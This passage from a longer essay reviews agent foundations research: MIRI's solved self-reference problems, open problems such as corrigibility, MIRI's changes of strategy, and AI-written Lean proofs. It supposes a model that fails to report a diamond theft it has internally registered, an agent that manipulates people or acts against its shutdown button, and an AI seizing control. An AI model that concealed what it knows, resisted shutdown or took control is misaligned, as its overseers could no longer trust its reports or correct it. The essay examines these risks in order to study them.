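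In 2021 ARC posed a version of this problem for trained models. Suppose a model predicts what a camera guarding a diamond in a vault will show, and its internal calculations reflect that a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. ARC asked how to train the model to report the theft when people can judge its answers only from the camera image. ARC considered many training methods and found a possible failure for each.

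No result comparable to FairBot has followed. In September 2026, Levine still describes what a learned concept is as a question for new mathematics. Answering it would require stating when a pattern in a network and an idea in a person's mind refer to the same thing, and researchers have no agreed way to do this.

### Selection or method

For each of the three solved problems, researchers could draw on decades-old work on provability logic, repeated games, or betting arguments for probability. Each problem also had a standard that a proof could meet, which was that no opponent exploits the program, that the players approach an equilibrium, or that no efficient trader exploits the market. The main obstacle in all three was self-reference, which researchers overcame by finding a point at which beliefs or actions are consistent with themselves.

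Unlike these problems, the open ones refer to people. Corrigibility depends on what counts as manipulating a programmer, and even the small version assumes that safe shutdown has already been defined, which Soares and colleagues admitted was unrealistic. Finding human concepts in a network depends on what people mean by their words.

A sceptic could explain this pattern as a selection effect: researchers try many problems, solve the ones that existing mathematics happens to fit, and then present those as evidence for their approach. Including the grain of truth problem makes the record look better than it is, since economists had already stated it precisely and MIRI's researchers had a tool that suited it. MIRI's 2014 agenda is a fairer sample because it listed the problems in advance. Its six supporting papers covered logical uncertainty, decision theory, trust in a successor, realistic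 models of the world, corrigibility and the learning of human values. Logical induction has since solved the first of these, and none of the others has had as strong a solution.

On the other hand, logical uncertainty did not look easy in 2014. Researchers had seventeen vague and partly contradictory desiderata, and they found the standard that made the problem solvable only when they found the solution. Corrigibility may look hopeless today only because nobody has found the corresponding standard. A small, overlapping group of people also found FairBot, reflective oracles and logical induction within about four years, which seems unlikely to be pure luck. They had learned to treat a paradox as a sign that a definition was too strict, and to look for the smallest change that would remove the paradox.

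But this skill applies to self-reference, so it gives good reason to expect progress on problems about how reasoners model themselves and each other, and much less reason to expect it on problems where the difficulty is describing what people want. In 2016 Critch hoped the same approach would work for decision theory and logical counterfactuals, which are a fair test because both involve self-reference. So far, Oesterheld and colleagues have found a theory of bounded choice, but nobody has a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

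### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI gradually stopped working on these problems, which is one reason to be careful with this record. Its 2018 update described new research directions that involved much more programming, and said that it would keep most of its results private by default. Agent foundations work continued alongside the new directions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer directions had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways later that year.

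The 2020 statement reported a lack of progress on the newer projects, not on the mathematics behind logical induction. The 2024 statement was mainly about a lack of time. Soares had explained in October 2023, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, that he no longer considered it feasible to solve alignment before powerful AI arrived, barring some "uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumphs".

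Soares gave three reasons. Work on understanding an AI system well enough to direct it would probably show people how to make it more powerful first. Regulators could not tell real solutions from false ones in a field without mature theories. And any theory would have to work the first time a system had a real opportunity to take control, in conditions unlike any test. He compared this to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would give wrong results for a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Mathematical proof doesn't remove this last worry, because a correct theorem may not describe the system that somebody builds.

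One reader replied that the Wright brothers spent years building better gliders and taking their own measurements. They solved steering quickly once the gliders flew well, the reader said, though people sometimes praise them for solving it before adding an engine. If AI is similar, MIRI's trouble was that it worked on theory before there was anything to measure, and more time would not have helped.

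Lack of time and lack of progress are also hard to separate, because whether a deadline is too short depends on how fast the work goes. Lack of time is a plausible explanation in the case of self-reference, where three strong results appeared in about four years. It is less convincing for corrigibility, where a decade of work has produced more proposals but no agreement about what a solution should achieve.

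### Who continues, and what cheap proofs change

The research continues, but it no longer has a centre like MIRI. Demski and Altair still work on agent foundations, and ARC still works on its estimators. Wyeth, at the University of Waterloo, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks from advanced AI. His co-authors listed affiliations with Google DeepMind, the Australian National University, Anthropic and the Median Group. Duclaux and Formenti are at ETH Zürich and EuroSafeAI. Levine maintains a public collection of open problems and invites mathematicians with no experience of AI safety to try them.

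These researchers can now get proofs with far less work than MIRI could in 2016. The Lean version of the FairBot theory runs to about 159,000 lines, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure themselves. Someone who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library needs to examine only ten basic definitions to know what the theorems are about.

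This kind of help suits some of the remaining questions very well. For example, how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate is a precise question with a definite answer, and an AI system might settle it without anyone having a new idea about alignment. This help is less suited to corrigibility. The two main theorems in the 2015 paper take a few lines of algebra to prove, and easier proofs would not have helped Soares and colleagues work out which goal to give the agent.

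Quick proofs could still speed up the search for definitions indirectly. MIRI dropped one of its requirements for logical uncertainty because of Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem, and Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to combine two properties that his existing algorithms could not. If researchers can learn within a day that a proposed definition is contradictory, or that a useless agent satisfies it, they can try many more definitions. Duclaux and colleagues have already shown some of this benefit by refuting an example in the 2022 paper, as well as answering open questions from it.

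This approach works best when we can state precisely what counts as a failure. For logical uncertainty, letting a trader make unlimited profits turned out to be such a failure. For corrigibility, we could prove that an agent never gains by changing the chance that somebody presses its shutdown button, but people would still have to decide whether an agent that persuades them with a good argument has manipulated them.
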